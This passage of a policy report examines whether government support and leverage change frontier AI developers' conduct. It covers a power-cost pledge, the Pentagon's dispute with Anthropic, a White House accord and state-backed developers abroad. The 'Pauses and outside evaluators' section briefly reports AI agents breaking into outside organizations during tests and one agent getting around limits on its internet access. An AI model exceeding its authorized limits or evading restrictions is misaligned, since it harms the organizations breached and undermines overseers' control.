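There is little evidence so far that the pledge itself changed what companies pay. The White House credited it with several deals between utilities and hyperscalers that were expected to save customers money, but Latitude Media's *Why energy bills keep rising* found that all of those deals predated the pledge. Twenty-five utilities had already adopted or proposed special rates for very large customers. Virginia's regulator, for example, created such a rate in November 2025. The rate requires customers that need at least 25 megawatts to sign 14-year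 contracts and pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve, even if they don't use it.

Utilities also asked regulators for $18.6 billion in rate increases in roughly the first seven months of 2026. Storms, fuel prices and older equipment raise bills too, so these requests are not proof that the companies broke their promises, and compliance is hard to judge from household bills.

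In July, the president extended the pledge to governors, utilities and data center developers, according to the EPA (2026). The White House now lists more than 300 organizations, but signing has not settled what each of them must do. A new Florida law requires large customers to pay their full cost of service. Regulators rejected the rates that Duke Energy, a signatory, proposed under that law, partly because Duke had not shown that its data center customers would bear the full cost (WUSF's *Regulators reject Duke’s data center rate structure*, 2026). Pennsylvania's consumer advocate argues that the binding rules of PPL, another signatory, fall short of its public promises (Times Leader's *Pa. consumer advocate files complaint aimed at forcing data centers to pay*).

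The pledge may still help regulators write binding rules. The grid operator PJM has proposed cutting power during shortages to new data centers that don't supply their own. PJM would compensate these data centers, but it noted that the pledge obliges signatories to waive the payment (Chilsen, 2026, *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable*). In September, the House passed a bill to limit the data center costs shifted to ratepayers. Analysts said the bill would mostly reinforce changes that states were already making (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

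Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, wants to go further and make the state's sales-tax exemption depend on meeting standards for power costs and the environment. That would be a true condition on public support. Klaus and MacCarthy put the exemption's projected cost at more than $517 million a year by fiscal 2031. The signatories have been much less willing to give up tax relief than to promise to pay for power. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump and Big Tech’s PR campaign for data centers*, every company at the signing except xAI belongs to the Data Center Coalition, which reportedly opposed ending Virginia's exemption.

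The pledge does not cover how companies secure, test or release models. It is evidence that frontier developers will accept a modest cost to keep building, though they may already have expected to pay it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon tried to get Anthropic to supply its models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes (Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026)).

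In February 2026, Anthropic refused Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's demand that it drop those limits. The entire contract was worth about five days of sales at the $14 billion annualized revenue Anthropic reported that month. If canceling the contract had been the Pentagon's only option, it would have had almost no financial leverage.

The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3 under two laws. This let it stop other contractors from using Claude in their military work, so Anthropic stood to lose far more than its own contract. Anthropic claims that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, but no court has confirmed that figure, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

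Anthropic still refused, and it sued. In August, a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" and permanently blocked it (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The designation rested on a law about adversaries who might sabotage military systems.

On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by a 2–1 vote. The second law refers to "any person" who might interfere with a system, so the majority held that the Pentagon did not need to show hostile intent. The judges also found that the order was issued because Anthropic had refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy on AI safety, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The Pentagon's evidence included a case in which Claude refused to answer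 researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. Unless the court overturns the decision, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude from its contracts.

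The dispute did not stop investors from backing Anthropic. Adevărul reported that the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on November 19, more than 400 times the value of the Pentagon contract. It might have raised more without the dispute, but it had other sources of money.

Anthropic did make smaller changes for its government customers. It supplied a special version of Claude and resolved some cases where the model had refused their requests, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But it kept the two limits at the center of the dispute. A company may accept many minor requests and still refuse one it considers a matter of principle, even if refusing costs it billions. The acceptance rule can account for such a refusal only by assigning the condition a very high cost, which outsiders cannot know in advance.

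The case is also a warning to supporters of safety conditions that a government with leverage over developers can use it to weaken their safeguards as well as strengthen them. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the ruling could turn a law aimed at compromised suppliers against American companies that restrict how the government uses their technology. An administration more concerned about safety might try to use the same law against a developer with poor model security, since a tampered model could also disrupt military systems.

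### The White House accord

Four days after the appeals court ruled against it, Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the same administration, as did Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord, dated September 29, 2026, calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. These terms address the conduct at issue much more directly than the power pledge does.

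The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and no tax relief, loan or permit appears to have depended on signing it. Companies may have signed to keep the president's goodwill or to make binding legislation less likely. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and on October 4 he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

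Signing is weak evidence that a company changed its conduct. An auditor who is chosen by the company and sees only the documents it selects could approve almost anything. An auditor's critical finding that led a company to delay a model or repair a safeguard would be better evidence.

### Pauses and outside evaluators

The largest known changes in developers' conduct in 2026 followed failures of their own systems. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. It also delayed until August 28 its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding success.

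On September 20, another OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters. After Anthropic's models breached three organizations during badly configured tests, the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

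These pauses slowed both training and release. At the monthly cost assumed in the earlier example, a two-week delay would cost about $230 million. A $420 million tax exemption could in principle pay for that delay, but OpenAI paused without being offered one.

The developers had several reasons to stop. They could face lawsuits from the organizations their models had attacked, and new laws if the incidents continued. Customers might not trust an agent that ignores its limits. An agent that can escape a test can also damage the developer's own systems. Fear of lawsuits, new laws or lost trust may therefore influence developers more than subsidies do, although the companies may simply have thought it unsafe to continue.

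A developer that pauses after an incident also gives up little if the model is not fit to release, and releasing it might hurt the developer more than waiting. A government seeking a delay would usually want one that the developer considered unnecessary, so it would have to offer much more in return.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and promised to embed outside evaluators in his company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Neither promise was conditional on public support. A rival's promise may have mattered more, since a company that refused would look less careful. The promises will change what the companies do only if the evaluators can see unreleased models and report problems without the company's approval.

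### How far the cases can be compared

These cases became known because they involved large sums, lawsuits or serious incidents, so they leave out any developer that quietly accepted a condition or turned down support. The pressures also overlapped. Within about three weeks in September, OpenAI dealt with a new incident, matched a rival's promise on evaluators and signed the White House accord, so no one can say how much each pressure contributed to its decisions.

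Companies may also have agreed to do things they already planned to do. This is most likely for the power pledge, because binding rates and earlier promises already covered much of what was in it. It may also be true of the accord, since Anthropic and OpenAI had promised two weeks earlier to admit outside evaluators.

None of the cases involved a large offer of public support to a frontier developer in return for safer conduct, so they cannot show that such an offer would fail. Intel's experience suggests that a company in financial trouble might accept demanding conditions.

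| Case | What the government offered or withheld | Size for the company | What the government asked | What the company did | Change in how it develops or releases models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS award to Intel, 2024–25 | Up to $7.9 billion in grants, later replaced by a share purchase | About 9% of planned US investment | Factories, limits on China and buybacks, then shares | Accepted both deals but delayed its Ohio factory | Not applicable; Intel makes chips |
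| Power-cost pledge, March 2026 | No formal support; political backing for data centers | Modest cost beside the value of a site | Full payment for power and grid upgrades | Seven companies signed; evidence of compliance is thin | None |
| Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026 | A $200 million contract, then access to military contractors | About five days of revenue, then a claimed loss of billions | Use of Claude for all lawful purposes | Refused and sued; one win, one loss, rehearing request pending in late November | Kept its two main limits; made smaller adjustments |
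| White House accord, September 2026 | No known support | No direct financial stake | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Six companies signed | None shown so far |
| Pauses after incidents, 2026 | Nothing | Possible lawsuits, new laws and lost customers | No public demand tied to support | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training; OpenAI shelved a release | Yes, at least temporarily |
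| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Nothing | Reputation beside competitors | No public demand tied to support | Anthropic promised access and OpenAI said it would match it | Promised, but not yet shown |

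## Public money in state-backed AI developers

Outside the United States, some governments fund AI developers directly. A developer is state-backed if a government supplies or arranges a large part of its capital or computing power. The usual examples are Mistral in France, G42 in the United Arab Emirates, Humain in Saudi Arabia and several Chinese companies. Governments supply nearly all of Humain's equity but probably less than a tenth of Mistral's. But there is no clear case in which a larger public share led a government to demand safer conduct.

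### Mistral

French politicians promote Mistral as a national champion, but private investors have supplied most of its money. In September 2026, the company raised €3 billion at a valuation of about €21 billion (Landauro and Howcroft, *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*). Samsung led the round with PSG Equity, a private firm, and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission helped to set up. Together with a loan from early 2026 and the earlier rounds listed in Invezz's *Mistral AI secures €1.7 billion as ASML becomes top backer* (2025), this round brings the total Mistral has raised since 2023 to about €6.5 billion, of which roughly €5.7 billion is equity. Anthropic raised more than ten times that total in its November stock market listing alone.

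Luxembourg's government invested €10 million in Mistral AI's latest round, according to Tageblatt's *Luxemburg investiert 10 Millionen Euro in Mistral AI* (2026). Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, is the more important public investor and has joined at least four rounds. Electron Libre's *The BPI's Opaque Dual Investment in Mistral AI* reported that the bank kept the size of its first two investments confidential. Bpifrance invested less than €400 million in the €1.7 billion round of 2025, because the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML supplied €1.3 billion and six other investors shared the rest with Bpifrance (École Polytechnique, 2025).

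The Scaleup Europe Fund is only partly public. The Commission has committed €1 billion to it, a fifth of its €5 billion target, and most of the other founding investors are private firms, foundations and pension funds. Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026) also lists Belfius, a bank controlled by the Belgian state, among Mistral's shareholders.

Suppose the Scaleup Europe Fund supplied €1 billion of the latest round, and Bpifrance and Belfius together supplied 5% of the equity funding that did not come from ASML in 2025. If a fifth of the fund's money counts as public, governments have supplied about €430 million, or 8% of Mistral's equity funding. If all of it counts as public, the share rises to 22%. These assumptions are guesses, but probably generous ones, since €1 billion would be a fifth of the fund and few funds would put that much into one company.

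The Commission also gave up most of the influence its money might have bought. According to the European Innovation Council's *Scaleup Europe Fund*, the Commission invests on the same terms as other investors and will not direct individual investments. EQT, a private investment firm, chooses the companies on commercial grounds. The Commission would therefore struggle to use the fund to make Mistral test its models.

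France has done more to arrange Mistral's computing than to pay for it. Two publicly owned banks, Bpifrance and La Banque Postale, were among the seven lenders behind an $830 million loan for 13,800 Nvidia chips near Paris, according to Linklaters. If all seven lent the same amount, the public share was about $237 million. The subsidy is at most the interest Mistral saves on that share.

Bpifrance and Mistral are also partners in Campus AI, a data center venture with Nvidia and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investment company. France's grid operator, RTE, signed a contract to speed up the campus's connection, with 240 megawatts due by the end of 2027 and a second step of 700 megawatts due before the end of 2029 (RTE, 2026). In June 2026, the partners announced plans for up to 3 gigawatts of capacity across France (Gulf Today, *MGX, Mistral and Bpifrance scale Campus AI to 3GW across France*,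 2026).

### The EU's gigafactories

The European Union is also offering public money for up to seven "AI gigafactories", large data centers where companies, universities and public bodies could train and run models. The EU would pay up to €500 million for each of four smaller sites and up to €1 billion for each of three larger ones, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. Participating countries would match the EU's total of up to €5 billion. With at least €20 billion of private investment, public money would make up about a third of the total.

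Much of the public money is still uncertain. The Commission has committed €1 billion, enough for the EU's part of the first phase, and the other €4 billion depends on the next EU budget, according to Sofokleous10's *Η Ελλάδα στις χώρες που διεκδικούν τα AI gigafactories της ΕΕ* (2026). Bidding closed on November 12, 2026. The Commission expects to choose the winners by early 2027, and they must open their sites within 18 months of signing contracts.

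Even at full size, the program would be modest by American standards. Sofokleous10 gives upper limits of 75,000 chips for a smaller site and 100,000 for a larger one, for a total of 600,000 across all seven sites. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, the seven sites together would draw 1.2 gigawatts, slightly more than Amazon's New Carlisle campus.

Bidders must show that their sites will use energy efficiently. The closest thing to a safety condition is a statement that technologies developed at the sites would comply with EU standards on data protection, safety, security and ethics (Avcioglu, 2026, *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories*). This may add little, because developers that sell in Europe must already follow EU law.

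The EU could ask for more because a joint European computing agency and the participating countries will buy computing time at the sites. They could give that time only to developers that accept outside evaluation, without relying on a site's owner to impose the condition. A developer that refused could still rent the private part of the same site, unless the contract applied the condition to every user.

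### G42 and Humain

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), launched Humain in May 2025. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both. In January 2026, a Saudi state infrastructure fund announced up to $1.2 billion of financing for Humain's data centers, but the terms were not yet binding. Humain therefore depends on the state for nearly all its equity and possibly for much of its debt.

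Public and private interests in G42 overlap so much that a precise figure for the public share would mean little. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, owns part of the company. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and a member of the ruling family. G42 also sells cloud services to Abu Dhabi's government, which budgeted 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) for its digital strategy from 2025 to 2027. Other suppliers will receive some of that money.

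Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024 came with a binding agreement on secure and responsible AI development, with assurances to the American and Emirati governments. The American government and Microsoft, a minority investor, obtained G42's best-known safeguards mainly because the company needed American chips, not because of Abu Dhabi's ownership.

### China

Chinese cities subsidize AI developers with vouchers for renting computing power. Beijing committed 100 million yuan (about $14 million) a year to companies that offer services based on large AI models, according to Qian and colleagues. Shenzhen announced a larger program in late 2024, worth up to 500 million yuan a year. These sums are small for the largest companies. Alibaba pledged 380 billion yuan over three years for AI and cloud computing, so the two programs together equal about 0.5% of its planned yearly spending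 in those areas.

Vouchers may matter more to younger companies, but cities also buy shares in them. In March 2025, state-owned investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu reportedly put a combined 1.8 billion yuan into Zhipu, a Beijing-based developer. Zhipu spent about 2.2 billion yuan on research and development in 2024, so the three investments would have covered about ten months of that spending. DeepSeek built its early models with money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it.

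State banks have announced much larger totals. Bank of China promised the AI industry at least 1 trillion yuan over five years, including at least 300 billion yuan of equity and bonds. If the other 700 billion yuan were loans at one percentage point below the market rate, borrowers would save 7 billion yuan a year once the bank had lent it all. Those borrowers would include chipmakers and robotics companies as well as model developers.

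Nobody can reliably add these amounts together. A national fund may invest in a city fund, which then invests in a developer, so the same yuan can appear in two announcements. State-owned companies also invest their own profits alongside tax money. A voucher may go to the data center that rents out the chips, which may keep part of its value by charging more. If a state bank has also lent to that data center, the developer gets cheaper computing without being recorded as the recipient.

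### South Korea

South Korea's program makes it easier to see what the government is paying for. In August 2025, the science ministry chose five teams to build Korean AI models and pledged about 530 billion won ($390 million), much of it as chips and data. The ministry planned to test the models every six months and drop the weakest teams.

In January 2026, South Korea's science ministry dropped NC AI and Naver Cloud, part of one of the country's largest internet companies, from its programme of support for AI developers. The ministry had told teams to develop their models independently, and it found that Naver's model relied on a component from a Chinese model. It could enforce this condition because it gave support in stages, judged the models itself and had other teams to fund. It could require security measures or outside evaluation in the same way, although the condition Naver failed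 concerned national independence.

### How the forms of support compare

The table leaves out general tax relief for data centers. American governments give OpenAI and Anthropic little direct support, and the support received by the owners of the data centers they use is worth only about 3% of hyperscalers' capital spending.

| Developer | Equity | Grants | Free or cheap computing | Loans | Government purchases | Public share |
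|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | €10 million from Luxembourg; other public amounts undisclosed | No large grant known | Some time on Leonardo, a public supercomputer, in 2023 | Part of an $830 million bank loan | €40 million partnership with Luxembourg, mostly licenses and support | About 8% of equity, on generous assumptions |
| G42 | Mubadala stake, amount undisclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Abu Dhabi cloud contracts | Large but hard to define |
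| Humain | PIF | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Up to $1.2 billion, announced but not binding | Not disclosed | Nearly all equity |
| Zhipu | 1.8 billion yuan from three cities in March 2025 | Mixed with other local support | Eligible for city vouchers | Cannot be separated | Cannot be separated | Substantial but uncertain |
| South Korean teams | None under this program | Help with data and staff | Most of 530 billion won, pledged | None under this program | None under this program | Higher for start-ups than for large companies |
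| OpenAI and Anthropic | Minority stakes held by foreign state funds | None known from the US government | None known | None known from the US government | Pentagon contracts of up to $200 million each in 2025 | Very small, apart from the foreign stakes |

### Foreign state funds in American labs

American labs have raised far more equity funding from foreign governments than from their own. Abu Dhabi's MGX invested in OpenAI in 2024 and was one of the first equity investors in Stargate. Singapore's sovereign fund GIC co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026, and MGX and Qatar's sovereign fund also took part. Saudi Arabia's Humain invested $3 billion in xAI the same month. When SpaceX bought xAI soon afterwards, that stake became roughly 0.25% of the combined company.

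Small stakes carry few votes, and some carry none. In 2024, a Mubadala company bought about $500 million of non-voting Anthropic shares from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has appointed OpenAI's board since October 2025, and a trust with no financial stake in Anthropic gained the power to elect most of Anthropic's directors.

American law also encourages foreign state funds to stay passive. The federal committee that reviews foreign investments can examine even a small stake in a company with sensitive technology if the investor gets a board seat, confidential technical information or a say in technical decisions. A fund that wanted to influence how a lab tests its models would risk a long review, and the US government might block the deal.

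A foreign government's fund gets little leverage from money it has already paid for shares, because it cannot take the money back. But it can withhold its next investment, so the prospect of more money gives the government leverage and fits the definition of public support. In a 2025 memo that *Wired* obtained, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that the implied promise of future investment could give Gulf funds soft power over the company. He still favored seeking their money, as long as it came without other demands.

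How much a lab would concede depends on how easily it could replace the fund. Suppose a lab is raising $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, including the new money. If losing one fund forced it to value its existing business 5% lower, it would have to give new investors another 0.4% of its shares, worth about $1.4 billion. It would accept a condition that cost less than that. If other investors would pay the original price, the fund has no leverage. Anthropic's successful listing suggests that it could now replace a fund with little or no cut in its valuation.

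### Whether public owners ask for safety

Governments sometimes push developers into disruptive changes. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips. The training runs failed repeatedly, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, and the model came out late. The government apparently had this influence without a known stake in the company, and used it to promote Chinese chips.

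China also requires security assessments, which focus heavily on political content, before companies offer many AI services to the public. The state imposes these assessments as a regulator, whether or not a company has state investors, so they aren't evidence that public funding improves safety.

Mistral's main safety duties also come from regulation. In July 2025, it agreed to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Neither Bpifrance nor Luxembourg appears to have made its investment conditional on testing, disclosure or the security of model weights.

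France had earlier tried to weaken those rules. In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the general-purpose models that developers like Mistral build. They proposed codes of conduct instead, initially without penalties. Bpifrance had already invested in Mistral. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who argued against strict rules, had helped finance the company and was reportedly a shareholder. The final law kept binding duties for the most capable models. It exempted less capable models from some requirements if they were open, meaning that anyone could download them.

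This episode does not prove that France was protecting its investment. Germany took the same side, although its best-known developer at the time, Aleph Alpha, relied mainly on private investors. Both governments may simply have wanted a European competitor to OpenAI. If so, having a national champion made them reluctant to regulate, and France's shares in its champion may have added little to that reluctance.

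These cases do not show that a larger public share brings more influence over safety. PIF surely has the power to make Humain test its models, but it has announced no such requirement. South Korea's ministry enforced a demanding condition without buying shares.

### The conflict of interest

A government that has put money and prestige into a developer wants that developer to succeed. If it orders a delay, it lowers the value of its investment, and the developer may lose customers to a foreign competitor. If it discloses a serious incident, it also embarrasses the ministers who promoted the company.

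Research on other industries suggests that this conflict affects enforcement. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), Konisky and Teodoro compared public and private organizations covered by American clean air and drinking water laws. The public ones broke the rules more often and were less likely to be penalized. AI developers are very different from water utilities, but their regulators could face the same difficulty in punishing another part of the state.

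A government's political stake in a developer can be a bigger problem than its financial stake. Luxembourg owns about 0.05% of Mistral, so a safety rule that cut the company's value by 10% would cost the country around €1 million. But its prime minister wants Luxembourg to lead Europe in applying AI. The Government of Luxembourg's *Mistral AI and Luxembourg enter into a strategic partnership* (2025) lists him and several other ministers, including the defense minister, as the government's signatories. Ending the partnership over a safety dispute would be an embarrassing reversal.

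Such a threat is even harder to believe when a government fears depending on other countries. In mid-2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to disable foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026). Mistral's chief financial officer cited political limits on access as a reason for Europe to have its own provider. A European government that agrees will hesitate to withdraw support from Mistral, which gives the company bargaining power over its funders.

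The conflict is weaker for some kinds of conduct than others. A state owner has good reason to secure model weights, because theft would reduce the value of its investment and might benefit a rival country. It has much less reason to slow training or let outsiders publish unfavorable test results.

Giving enforcement to a body with no stake in the developer would reduce the problem. The EU partly does this by having the Commission, rather than the French government, enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. But the Commission now also invests indirectly in Mistral through the Scaleup Europe Fund. EQT manages that investment independently, but Commission officials would still be enforcing the law against a company whose success they have publicly backed.
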